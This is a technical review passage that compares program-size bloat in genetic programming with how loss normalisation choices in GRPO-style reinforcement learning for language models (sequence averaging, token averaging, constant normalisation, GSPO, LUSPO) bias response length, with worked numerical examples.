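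These results fit the protection theory particularly well. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but all the code that affected any program's output fitted within 721 node positions around the root. Most of the protection came from constants, which are subtrees whose output is the same for every input. For example, an input ANDed with its negation always gives 0. Changes below a constant usually have no effect. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers fell below a constant, and only about 0.4% of those reduced fitness, compared with roughly 40% of the few that fell elsewhere.

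If growth depends on damaged children, it should stop once trees are too large for crossover to damage them. Langdon estimated where this happens. The chance that a cut hits the important code is about the size of that code divided by the size of the tree. With one cut per child, the expected number of hits per generation falls to one when

tree size ≈ population size × size of the important code

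For 500 programs with 497 important nodes, the product is 248,500 nodes. Beyond this size, most generations should have little or no selection, and tree size should wander up and down.

Langdon tested the idea in ten runs of 100,000 generations with populations of 50 programs, for which the estimate was about 25,000 nodes. The largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but every population later shrank. At the end, the average tree was between 0.01% and 6% of the size of the largest tree in its run. The median of the mean tree sizes was 42,507 nodes, so the estimate roughly indicates the size around which populations fluctuate, not the maximum they can reach.

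Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, found similar rises and falls in program size on a problem with continuous fitness, approximating the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². They ran 11 populations of 48 programs for up to a million generations. One population became trapped with mostly five-node trees. The other ten repeatedly grew beyond 64 million nodes and then collapsed, and seven runs ended because the computer ran out of memory. In populations with huge trees, every program had the same fitness in many generations.

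In their ten runs with 4,000 programs, by contrast, every population reached the limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000. Fitness also kept improving, typically through more than a thousand increasingly small steps, and most of these runs ended with an average error below 0.0001. The growth therefore had some benefit, but the gains were tiny compared with the increase in size.

The collapses count against the simplest version of drift. When every tree has the same fitness, size wanders, as it does when an experimenter switches selection off. Long programs still outnumber short ones at that point, so if this alone drove growth, growth should continue. Langdon's account of these runs relies on selection removing small, damaged trees, so it is close to the protection theory.

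### What each explanation needs

| Explanation | What the operator must do | What selection must do |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover bias | Keep producing very short programs | Reject them because they score badly |
| Drift | Keep producing new programs, without a strong bias against length | Keep those that match the best fitness so far |
| Removal bias | Replace subtrees with others of unrelated size | Reject children that lost important code |
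| Protection | Damage programs when it hits important code | Reject the damaged children |

All four explanations need both an operator and selection. With exact copying, selection could favour the longer programs in the first population, but growth would end once their copies filled the population. Without selection, symmetric crossover would not change the expected mean program length.

These explanations differ in how much they depend on a particular operator. Crossover bias and removal bias depend on how subtree crossover cuts and joins trees. Protection needs only an operator that often does damage, and drift could occur with almost any source of variation. Price's equation attributes the expected growth to selection in every case, because long programs leave more offspring. But crossover helps create that advantage by producing short programs that fail or by damaging short programs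 more often, so a different operator could reduce selection-induced growth even if the fitness score stayed the same.

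## Does growth stop when the variation operator is changed?

Changing the operator can greatly slow program growth. In Langdon's experiments, however, it stopped growth only when the search kept a single program instead of a population. Later methods also stopped growth in populations, by rejecting children of unwanted lengths. Each of these changes also tests what causes bloat, although most alter several possible causes at once.

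### Two mutations and four search methods

Langdon (1998) returned to the artificial ant and compared four search methods. Three keep one current program and repeatedly try a mutated copy of it. Typically, a hill climber rejects worse copies, a strict hill climber also rejects equally good ones, and simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse one. The fourth uses a population. Langdon ran each method with two versions of a mutation that replaces a subtree.

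| Search method | Unbiased mutation | Length-neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | Bloat | No bloat |
| Hill climbing | Bloat | No bloat |
| Strict hill climbing | Bloat | No bloat |
| Population | Bloat | Bloat |

Despite its name, the unbiased mutation is the one that always produced bloat. Langdon's explanation was that operators with no length bias tend to sample bigger trees, presumably because there are so many more of them. The length-neutral mutation ties the size of a mutated program more closely to the size of the original.

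Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes. One is this tendency to sample bigger trees, and the other is competition within a population, which favours longer programs because they can usually reproduce more accurately. A single-program search has no such competition. If a mutation damages the copy, a hill climber discards it and tries again from the same program, so a fragile program only slows the search.

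The design is strong because it varies the operator and the search method separately. With length-neutral mutation, growth returned only when there was a population, so the mutation alone cannot explain it. But the comparison used one problem and no crossover, and it does not show that the first cause, the tendency to sample bigger trees, produces growth without selection. Langdon and Poli had already attributed growth on the same problem to selection, so that tendency may need selection too.

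### Crossovers that match sizes

Langdon, in *Size Fair and Homologous Tree Genetic Programming Crossovers*, then applied the idea of controlling size changes to crossover. Size-fair crossover has four steps:

1. Choose two parents and a cut in the first parent in the usual way. Let *s* be the size of the subtree that the cut removes.
2. In the second parent, ignore every subtree with more than 2*s* + 1 nodes. The child can then be at most *s* + 1 nodes longer than the first parent.
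3. Draw the size of the replacement at random. It equals *s* with probability 1/*s*. All the available shorter sizes are equally likely, and so are all the longer ones, with the two probabilities balanced to make the expected change zero. If there are no shorter sizes, or no longer ones, the replacement has exactly *s* nodes.
4. Choose at random among the second parent's subtrees of that size.

Suppose size-fair crossover removes five nodes from the first parent, and the second parent is an 11-node binary tree with five nodes in each branch. The second parent's subtrees have 1, 3, 5 or 11 nodes. The replacement has five nodes with probability 1/5 and each of the other sizes with probability 4/15, so the possible changes of −4, −2 and +6 nodes average to zero. Standard crossover would insert an average of three nodes from this tree whether it removed five nodes or one. When size-fair crossover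 removes a leaf, it always inserts a leaf.

Homologous crossover differs only in the last step. It picks the subtree of the chosen size whose position is closest to that of the removed subtree. Two positions are close if their paths from the root separate deep in the tree. The aim is to move code into a context like the one it came from.

Langdon compared the three crossovers on four problems, with three ways of creating the first population and 50 runs of each combination. Each run lasted 50 generations, with no limit on program size or depth. Programs grew in all 36 settings, but far less with the new operators. The table gives the results for the standard way of creating the first population, which produced programs averaging about 14 nodes.

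| Problem | Final mean size, standard | Size-fair | Homologous | Runs that found a solution (standard, size-fair, homologous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 752 | 116 | 85 | 39, 38, 37 |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 735 | 119 | 105 | 13, 7, 9 |
| 6-multiplexer | 731 | 138 | 121 | 39, 47, 46 |
| 11-multiplexer | 684 | 176 | 156 | 37, 49, 47 |

Size-fair crossover prevented between 76% and 86% of the growth on these problems, and homologous crossover prevented slightly more. Langdon found no loss of search efficiency overall. Homologous crossover changed programs less often. On the fifth-degree polynomial, 16% of its children were identical to their first parent, compared with 7% for size-fair crossover and 5% for standard crossover.

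The reason the new operators worked is less clear. Langdon had expected the result based on the drift explanation, because the operators sample programs of neighbouring lengths. But he pointed out that matching the inserted subtree to the removed one also suppresses removal bias, in which case the remaining growth probably came from code that has no effect. The upper bound on the inserted subtree could also have slowed growth.

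The later crossover-bias theory gives another explanation, which is that size-fair crossover makes fewer tiny programs. If both parents are copies of the 11-node tree above, standard crossover produces a single leaf about 5% of the time. Size-fair crossover never does, because when it cuts at the root, the second parent has no larger subtree, so a whole tree must replace a whole tree. All these theories predict less growth under size-fair crossover, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

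### Operator equalisation

Dignum and Poli, in *Operator Equalisation and Bloat Free GP*, left crossover as it was and filtered its children. The user sets a maximum length, divides the permitted lengths into classes and gives each class a target share of the population. Together these targets form a histogram. Each class also has an acceptance probability. The system makes a child, looks up the probability for its length, and accepts or discards it at random. It goes on making children until it has accepted enough. After each generation, it adjusts every class:

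new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (target − actual)/target

For example, if a class has a target of 200 programs but contains 250, its acceptance probability falls by 0.025.

Dignum and Poli tested the method with 10,000 programs of at most 100 nodes. With equal targets for every class, the population roughly matched the histogram within about 20 generations, and average length settled at a fixed value with every target they tried. The method is designed to control length, so its effect on fitness is more informative. On a parity problem, where programs must determine whether an even number of ten inputs are 1, targets that favoured long programs beat a plain length limit. On a polynomial with ten variables, every target they tried did worse than the plain limit. A fixed histogram therefore controls size reliably but can direct the search to the wrong lengths.

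Silva and Dignum (2009), in *Extending Operator Equalisation*, removed the fixed maximum and let the target adapt during the run. Silva (2011), in *Reassembling Operator Equalisation*, gives the rule:

capacity of a class = population size × mean fitness of the class / sum of the mean fitnesses of all classes

If 500 programs fall into three length classes with mean fitnesses of 1, 2 and 2, the capacities are 100, 200 and 200. The system accepts a child if its class has room. If the class is full, the system accepts the child only if it is the best in that class. If the child's length lies outside the existing classes, the system accepts it only if it is the best program of the run so far, and opens a new class for it.

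Silva and Dignum reported better fitness, smaller programs or both in most cases. Silva and Vanneschi (2009), in *Operator equalisation, bloat and overfitting*, compared this version with a more efficient one on a drug-data problem and found no bloat in either.

Rejected children use computation because the system has to create each one. The adaptive version must also run each child on the test cases before rejecting it, because the child might be the best in its class or of the run. Silva acknowledges that the method is inefficient and that one generation can require very different amounts of computation for different techniques. She compares methods by generation, so her results do not show which does best with the same amount of computation.

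### Why the filter works

In her 2011 experiments, Silva started from the idea that operator equalisation succeeds by keeping out short programs that score badly and long ones that bring no improvement. She tried to reproduce its success with two older techniques, brood recombination and dynamic limits. Brood recombination makes several pairs of children from the same parents and keeps the best two. Dynamic limits reject any program deeper than the current limit unless it is the best so far. The task was to predict how much of an oral drug dose reaches the bloodstream, using 241 molecular measurements for each of 260 compounds.

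Brood recombination kept short programs out of the population but reduced growth only slightly. Adding dynamic limits still did not bring the results close to those of operator equalisation. The difference came from the target histogram, which was almost flat. In nearly every generation, a few programs scored so badly that the other scores were nearly equal by comparison, so the formula gave most classes about the same capacity. When Silva made the capacities exactly equal, average length stayed about the same and fitness on the training data was significantly better, but fitness on other compounds did not differ significantly.

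Silva concluded that a flat target works by keeping the search among short programs even after longer ones have scored better, and so questioned whether crossover bias contributed much to the method's earlier successes. But the brood result is weak evidence against the crossover-bias theory. Brood recombination discards the shortest children earlier than a tournament would, which still raises the mean length, so the theory gives little reason to expect growth to stop.

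### How size limits can speed up growth

Dignum and Poli found that a hard limit on program length can make early growth faster. The limit makes the shortest programs more common, so selection has more of them to discard.

Dignum and Poli tested this prediction with selection on, using a four-input parity problem and size limits of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes. For the first 10 or 15 generations, until programs reached the limit, tighter limits led to longer programs. The effect appeared in the most common program length, which researchers rarely report and which may not change with the mean. The limit still caps the final size. They recommend imposing a limit only later in the run, for example once average size passes a threshold.

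They also changed selection while leaving crossover alone. With fitness otherwise flat, they barred a program from becoming a parent once it had appeared more than a set number of times. Crossover keeps making the same short programs, so the rule excluded mostly short parents. Average length rose, even when the limit was 200 appearances. On the ant problem, with normal selection, they did the opposite, penalising each program until it had appeared often enough, and growth fell considerably. Selecting against the short programs that crossover produces is therefore enough to cause growth, though these runs do not show how much of ordinary bloat arises this way.

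### Parsimony pressure

Parsimony pressure changes which programs selection favours without changing the variation operator. One form is the per-node penalty mentioned earlier. Another, lexicographic parsimony pressure, uses size only to break ties between equally fit programs. Even a tie-break may remove programs that the search needs.

*Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a search that keeps one program and adds, deletes or replaces one leaf at a time. Each leaf is a positive or negative entry for one of *n* variables. In one test problem, a variable counts towards fitness only if its positive leaves outnumber its negative ones by at least *c*. Suppose *c* is 2 and a variable has no leaves yet. The first positive leaf lengthens the program without raising its fitness,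 so the tie-break rejects it and the search may never finish. Without the tie-break, the search solved this problem efficiently in experiments.

In another of their problems, a variable needs a two-thirds majority of positive leaves and earns a bonus for a larger margin. The search succeeds with the tie-break, but without it, bloat makes the search fail. Programs bloat because the score rewards extra leaves, even though the mutation is as likely to add a leaf as to delete one and there is no population. This also qualifies Langdon's result with the ant.

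### Why a successful fix may not reveal the cause

A control can stop growth without acting on its cause, as in the earlier example of a length penalty that offsets the operator. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) sorts controls by the stage at which they act: evaluation, selection, breeding or survival. Despite its name, operator equalisation acts at survival rather than breeding, because it decides which children to keep. Filtering children by length is a form of selection, and the adaptive version also filters them by fitness.

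Price's equation does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose every parent has ten nodes and produces one child with eight nodes and one with twelve, and a filter rejects the longer children. Mean length falls from 10 nodes to 8. If an experimenter counts only the accepted children, the fall appears in the transmission term, as if crossover shortened programs. If the experimenter counts all the children and treats the filter as the next round of selection, it appears in the covariance term.

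Size-fair crossover is easier to interpret because it discards no children, so the reduction in growth comes from the operator. But the growth it prevents is not operator-induced in the strict sense, because standard crossover would have left the expected mean length unchanged if fitness were flat.

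## How does normalising the loss by length favour some lengths over others?

Changing the loss normalisation in language-model training is the closest equivalent to replacing the crossover operator in genetic programming. Three normalisations are common. The algebra shows which lengths each one favours, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### The three losses

Suppose the model writes G responses to a prompt. Response i has L_i tokens and an advantage A_i, which all its tokens share. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The token contributes

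m = min(ρ × A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the typical ε of 0.2, a token in a good response stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. GRPO's clipping rule comes from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

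The three losses add up the same contributions but divide them by different numbers. Without the optional penalty for straying from a reference model, they are:

- Sequence averaging: loss = −(1/G) × Σ_i (1/L_i) × Σ_t m
- Token averaging: loss = −(1/Σ_j L_j) × Σ_i Σ_t m
- Constant normalisation: loss = −(1/(G × C)) × Σ_i Σ_t m

The original GRPO uses sequence averaging. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses token averaging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose constant normalisation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and call their version of the algorithm Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". C can be any fixed number, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and it only sets the overall size of the update.

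The losses are easiest to compare at the first update after the model has written its responses. Every ρ is then 1, so clipping has no effect, and the gradient of ρ equals the gradient of the token's log-probability. Since the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response, each loss moves the parameters in the direction

Σ_i w_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where the weight w_i is

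- A_i/(G × L_i) for sequence averaging,
- A_i/Σ_j L_j for token averaging,
- A_i/(G × C) for constant normalisation.

Only sequence averaging makes a response's weight depend on its own length. In later updates on the same responses, ρ varies between tokens and clipping removes some tokens, so the weights are approximate.

### A group of four responses

Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 200 and 600 tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so GRPO's advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows each weight multiplied by the group size, four, with C set to 1,000.

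| Response | Length | Sequence averaging | Token averaging | Constant normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
| Correct | 300 | 1/300 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
| Wrong | 200 | −1/200 | −1/300 | −1/1,000 |
| Wrong | 600 | −1/600 | −1/300 | −1/1,000 |

Under sequence averaging, the short response counts three times as much as the long one, both among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. The other two normalisations give all four responses the same weight, apart from the sign.

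Token averaging and constant normalisation weight tokens differently across prompts. The formula in *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in a prompt's own group of responses, so if one prompt's responses are ten times as long as another's, each of their tokens gets a tenth of the weight. With a constant divisor, tokens from both prompts get the same weight.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division changes how much each prompt counts. With one correct response out of eight, for example, it roughly triples every advantage. Because the divisor is the same for all responses to a prompt, it does not favour one length over another within the group.

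### Short correct answers and long wrong ones

According to Liu and colleagues, sequence averaging biases the model towards short answers when it is right and long answers when it is wrong. This is because short correct answers get larger updates than long correct ones, and long wrong answers get smaller penalties than short wrong ones. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, make the dependence on length explicit by rewriting the GRPO objective so that each response has an effective advantage of A_i/L_i.

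Training can favour a long wrong answer even though its weight is negative. Suppose the two wrong answers in the example begin with different tokens, and the model is equally likely to choose either token. Lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. With equal weights, the two effects cancel and the odds stay even. Sequence averaging pushes down the short answer's first token three times as strongly, so the odds shift towards the long answer. For the same reason, the odds between the two correct answers shift towards the short one. These shifts have opposite effects on mean length, so the net effect depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

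*DAPO* makes a similar argument about individual tokens. In the 600-token wrong answer, each token has a weight of −1/600. If the answer is long because the model kept repeating itself, each repetition gets a very small penalty. *DAPO* reports that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it attributes an "unhealthy" increase in response length to sequence averaging. The paper also predicts that the model will learn too little from good long responses.

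Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator. When a response is longer, the numerator also grows, because it sums over more terms.

If all the tokens of a response moved the parameters in the same direction, dividing by length would make the updates from a 300-token response and a 100-token response equally large. If the directions were unrelated, the sum over tokens would grow only with the square root of the length, so after the division the shorter response's update would be about 1.7 times as large. However, the choice between two responses depends on the tokens where they diverge, and each of those tokens has three times as much weight in the shorter response.

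Fatemi and colleagues prove a similar result for two correct responses with the same advantage and similar starting probabilities. The first token of the shorter response generally gets the larger update. The condition for this result contains the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the division by length that Liu and colleagues want to remove. The two groups therefore agree about correct answers more than the objection suggests.

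Samineni and colleagues attribute more of the effect to giving every token in a response the same credit, combined with the division by length. Equal credit is crude and makes the updates noisier, but constant normalisation and the basic REINFORCE formula also use it. The weights depend on length because of the division.

### The same division in PPO code

Some open-source implementations of PPO for language models also divide the loss by response length, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues found this in all five they examined: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The PPO objective, as they write it, simply sums over the tokens, and they note that this mismatch between objective and implementation existed before GRPO.

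They suspect that the length normalisation came from pretraining code. In pretraining, engineers pack text into sequences of a fixed length, so averaging over a sequence divides by a constant and keeps the numbers in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, the same function divides by each response's token count, which varies. A one-line change corrects this by dividing by a constant instead.

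How far the code departs from PPO depends partly on which statement of PPO is used. *DAPO*, for example, writes the objective as an expectation at a single token position, which doesn't specify how to combine tokens from responses of different lengths. The audit matters whichever statement is used, because SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reported growing responses under PPO, and their code also contained GRPO's length division. Their results therefore don't show that growth occurs without it.

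### When the wrong answers are longer

Token averaging gives every response in a group the same weight on its log-probability, but the correct and wrong responses can still contribute unequal totals to the update. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this sign-length coupling in *Balanced Aggregation*.

Suppose k of the G responses are correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one an advantage of −√(k/(G−k)). Multiplying the size of each advantage by the number of responses that have it gives √(k(G−k)) on both sides, so the two sides start out balanced. Token averaging then counts every token. If T₊ and T₋ are the mean lengths of the correct and wrong responses, and d₊ and d₋ are the average token gradients on each side, the update is proportional to

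√(k(G−k)) × (T₊ × d₊ − T₋ × d₋) / Σ_j L_j

The side with the longer responses therefore contributes more to the update. In the example, the correct responses average 200 tokens and the wrong ones 400, so the update pushes up the probabilities of 400 tokens and pushes down those of 800. Sequence averaging removes the effect of mean length, so the two sides have equal weight.

Wrong responses are often longer than correct ones. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,204 tokens when it was right and 10,436 when it was wrong. Sign-length coupling depends on the length gap between correct and wrong answers to the same problem. These averages overstate that gap because they compare answers to different problems, and hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

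Huang and colleagues group Dr. GRPO with token averaging. This is right for the responses to a single prompt, because a constant divisor also weights every token equally, so the update still raises the probability of 400 tokens and lowers that of 800. The basic REINFORCE gradient has the same imbalance. Sign-length coupling therefore comes from following the gradient of expected reward when wrong answers are longer, rather than from a distortion added by token averaging.

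Huang and colleagues also found that the training loss stayed well above zero with token averaging but remained close to zero with sequence averaging. They treat this as confirmation of the coupling. The difference does confirm that wrong responses were longer, but it is little evidence of whether the updates were distorted. When every ρ is 1, the sequence-averaged loss is the mean advantage with its sign reversed, which is always zero. The token-averaged loss in the example is (800 − 400)/1,200, or 1/3. Both values depend only on the lengths and advantages, not on the gradients.

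Their alternative, balanced aggregation, averages over the tokens of the correct responses and the tokens of the wrong responses separately, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each group. In the example, on the scale of the table, each correct response has a weight of 1/200 and each wrong one −1/400. Each wrong response now counts half as much as a correct one because the wrong responses are longer on average. Within each group, length no longer affects the weight, which removes the preferences that Liu and colleagues describe there.

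### Which normalisation has the length bias?

Some recent writers attribute the length bias to token averaging instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that token averaging lets long responses dominate and that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove this bias. Verma recommends switching to sequence averaging if responses grow while accuracy stays flat. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, made the same switch because of the "length bias" of token averaging when they trained an agent that searches images and the web.

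Much of the disagreement comes from measuring weight in different units. A response's log-probability gradient is its length times its average token gradient. The same update therefore has two descriptions:

| Normalisation | Weight on the response's log-probability | Weight on its average token gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | A_i/(G × L_i) | A_i/G |
| Token averaging | A_i/Σ_j L_j | A_i × L_i/Σ_j L_j |
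| Constant normalisation | A_i/(G × C) | A_i × L_i/(G × C) |

Liu and colleagues measure the effect of normalisation by log-probability, under which sequence averaging favours short responses and token averaging is neutral. Fan and colleagues measure it by the average token gradient, under which sequence averaging is neutral and token averaging favours long responses.

A response's log-probability is the appropriate measure for the bias that Liu and colleagues describe. REINFORCE weights the gradient of this log-probability by the reward or advantage alone, whereas sequence averaging also divides it by the response's length. A long response has more token terms in the gradient because the model made more choices in writing it.

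Verma is right that long responses contribute more to the total under token averaging. The guide also says that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, but this describes sequence averaging. In the example, token averaging penalises each token of the 600-token answer as heavily as each token of the 200-token answer, while sequence averaging penalises it a third as heavily. Switching from token averaging to sequence averaging would therefore introduce the weakness that Verma wants to remove. Sequence averaging divides by each response's own length, which Dr. GRPO was designed to correct.

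Fan and colleagues raise a different, reasonable concern. Their agent can make up to 35 tool calls, so a few responses may be far longer than the rest and supply most of the update. They measure this with an effective sample size, (Σ L_i)²/Σ L_i². For the four responses in the example it is 2.88, so the update is about as concentrated as one from 2.88 equally long responses. Sequence averaging keeps it at 4. Greater concentration can make training noisier and less stable, but it does not in itself train the model to write more.

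Under token averaging, the imbalance between the two sides equals the number of responses times the covariance between length and advantage. In the example, the covariance is −100 and the imbalance is −400 tokens. The selection term in Price's equation is also a covariance with length, but it uses the number of offspring instead of the advantage. If long and short responses score equally well, the covariance between length and advantage is zero and the imbalance disappears. The 1/L_i factor in sequence averaging remains whether or not length is related to the score.

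When long responses tend to be wrong, token averaging penalises them more than sequence averaging does. In the example, token averaging gives the 600-token wrong answer a weight of −1/300, while sequence averaging gives it −1/600. The algebra therefore does not support the idea that token averaging rewards length for its own sake.

### PPO and negative rewards

Fatemi and colleagues also describe a bias caused by how PPO estimates advantages. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Each token's advantage depends on how this prediction changes from that token onwards, with later changes counting for less. A parameter λ, often 0.95, sets how quickly their weight falls.

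Suppose the value model's predictions hardly change during a response of T tokens, so the only surprise comes at the end. Let R be the difference between the actual reward and the last prediction. The last token gets an advantage of R, the one before it 0.95R, the one before that 0.95²R, and so on. A token 100 positions before the end gets less than 1% of R. For any long response, these advantages add up to about R/(1−λ), which is 20R. Averaging over the response's tokens gives

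average loss ≈ −R/(T × (1−λ))

If the reward R is −0.5, the loss is about 0.05 for a 200-token response and 0.017 for a 600-token one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative. When the reward is positive, the loss is negative and shorter responses have the lower loss, so PPO favours them. If λ is 1, every token gets about the same advantage and the average loss no longer depends on length, but errors in the value model's predictions matter more as responses get longer.

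Inferring a preference for length from a lower loss needs more support. An update changes only the probabilities of tokens, and the loss may be a poor guide to those changes. In GRPO with sequence averaging, for instance, the two wrong responses in the example have the same loss, but their log-probabilities have different weights.

The distribution of the advantages suggests a more direct mechanism. The penalty for a wrong answer falls mostly on its last few dozen tokens, and most heavily on the token that ends the response. This makes the model more likely to continue. Fatemi and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO, that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the end token. But the update also lowers the probability of the earlier tokens that continued the response, which makes the model more likely to stop at those points. Because the result covers only the end token, it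 doesn't show which effect is larger.

Their experiment comes close to a test with flat fitness. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response got a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer and the loss fell during training. Since all responses scored the same, the reward did not favour longer ones, and the growth appears to be optimiser-induced. The falling loss is weaker evidence than they suggest, because their formula has length in the denominator and the loss would fall as length grew, whatever caused the growth. This kind of run also can't show how much of the growth came from dividing by length and how much from setting λ below 1.

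Under GRPO, by contrast, responses to the same four problems quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every answer was wrong, so the only training signal left was the penalty for straying from the reference model. Fatemi and colleagues think short responses probably incur a smaller penalty, but this is uncertain because GRPO normally averages that penalty over tokens too.

They also trained on problems that the model could sometimes solve, using three sets of four problems with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. Under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. This fits their theory, but the rewards now differed between responses. If the shorter attempts at these problems were also more often correct, selection by the reward could have shortened the responses even without the loss normalisation.

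## What happens to response length when only the normalisation is changed?

Removing the division by response length made the model's wrong answers shorter in one group's experiments and made responses 50% to 60% longer in another's. Both results are consistent with the algebra, because the division favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. The result depends on which effect was stronger before the change.

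### Removing the division from GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with their own Dr. GRPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Both runs used competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and neither run penalised the model for straying from a reference model.

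At first, responses grew longer as reward rose under both losses, so at least some of the growth did not depend on dividing by response length. When reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's. This matches the prediction that sequence averaging penalises long wrong answers too weakly.

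Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had extra pretraining on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which many researchers had taken as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO largely removed the rise in length. The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen models, which Liu and colleagues suspect were pretrained on many worked questions and answers.

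However, Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, so removing it could also affect average length if hard problems lead to longer answers. Removing the division by length is the more likely reason that wrong answers became shorter, since that division acts directly on them, but only a run that removed it alone could confirm this.

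The average length of wrong answers is also hard to compare over time. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong tend to be harder, which may make its answers to them longer. This matters less when comparing the two losses, because reasoning performance was about the same with Dr. GRPO as with GRPO.

### Removing the division from GSPO

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, removed the same factor from a different loss and got longer responses. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that compares the new and old probabilities of a whole response instead of each token. Its ratio for response i is

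s_i = (π_new(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x))^(1/L_i)

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios ρ. The loss is

loss = −(1/G) × Σ_i min(s_i × A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A_i)

The exponent 1/L_i in this loss has the same effect as an explicit division by length, because the gradient of log s_i is the gradient of the response's log-probability divided by L_i. At the first update, each response therefore has a weight of A_i/(G × L_i), as it does under sequence averaging.

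GSPO clips whole responses, so once s_i moves too far, every token in the response stops contributing to the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues set ε_low to 0.002 and ε_high to 0.0025, following *DAPO* in allowing more room for increases than for decreases. With these settings, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens drops out of the update once its probability has fallen to about a seventh of its original value. A correct answer of the same length stays in until its probability is about twelve times as high as it was originally.

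According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, correct and wrong answers are roughly balanced in GRPO, so dividing by response length has little overall effect on length. GSPO clips far more tokens and removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and responses shrink because the division favours shorter correct answers.

As an illustration, suppose a model is equally likely to give any of four answers to a prompt, two of 100 tokens and two of 300 tokens, with one correct and one wrong answer at each length. Suppose also that one update raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, by 30% for short answers and 10% for long answers with the division, and by 20% for all answers without it. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one gives the following mean lengths.

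| Answers in the update | Mean length with the division | Mean length without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Correct only | 195.5 | 200 |
| Wrong only | 205.6 | 200 |

When both kinds of answer are present, the two preferences cancel. If clipping removes the wrong answers, the division shortens responses. The example illustrates the direction of the effect, not its size, because it treats the answers as separate options, whereas a real model's answers share parameters.

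Liu, Yin and colleagues first compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images as well as text, and changed only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, even though both losses divide by length. This fits their explanation, but the two losses differ in how they compute the ratio as well as in how they clip. The paper also doesn't report how many correct and wrong answers clipping removed, which would test the explanation more directly.

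They then proposed Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), which multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the division by length and leaves a first-update weight of A_i/G, which differs from the weight under constant normalisation only by a fixed factor. LUSPO keeps GSPO's clipping rule and still divides advantages by the standard deviation, so it isolates the effect of length normalisation better than Dr. GRPO does. The table gives the average number of tokens per response on validation problems.

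| Starting model | GSPO | LUSPO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 63% |

On the image model, response length collapsed under GSPO but stayed high under LUSPO. The reward in these experiments also included up to 0.5 for following the required format and a penalty of up to 0.3 for responses close to the maximum length. For the two text models, this penalty began only at 28,672 tokens, far above the averages in the table. It was also the same for both losses, so it is unlikely to explain the difference in length.

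These averages do not separate correct answers from wrong ones. If the explanation is right, much of the increase should come from correct answers, because GSPO had been pushing those to be short. LUSPO's models also scored 2.9 and 6.9 percentage points higher on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), so training may have kept some of the extra length because longer answers were more often correct.

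### Changing the data instead of the loss

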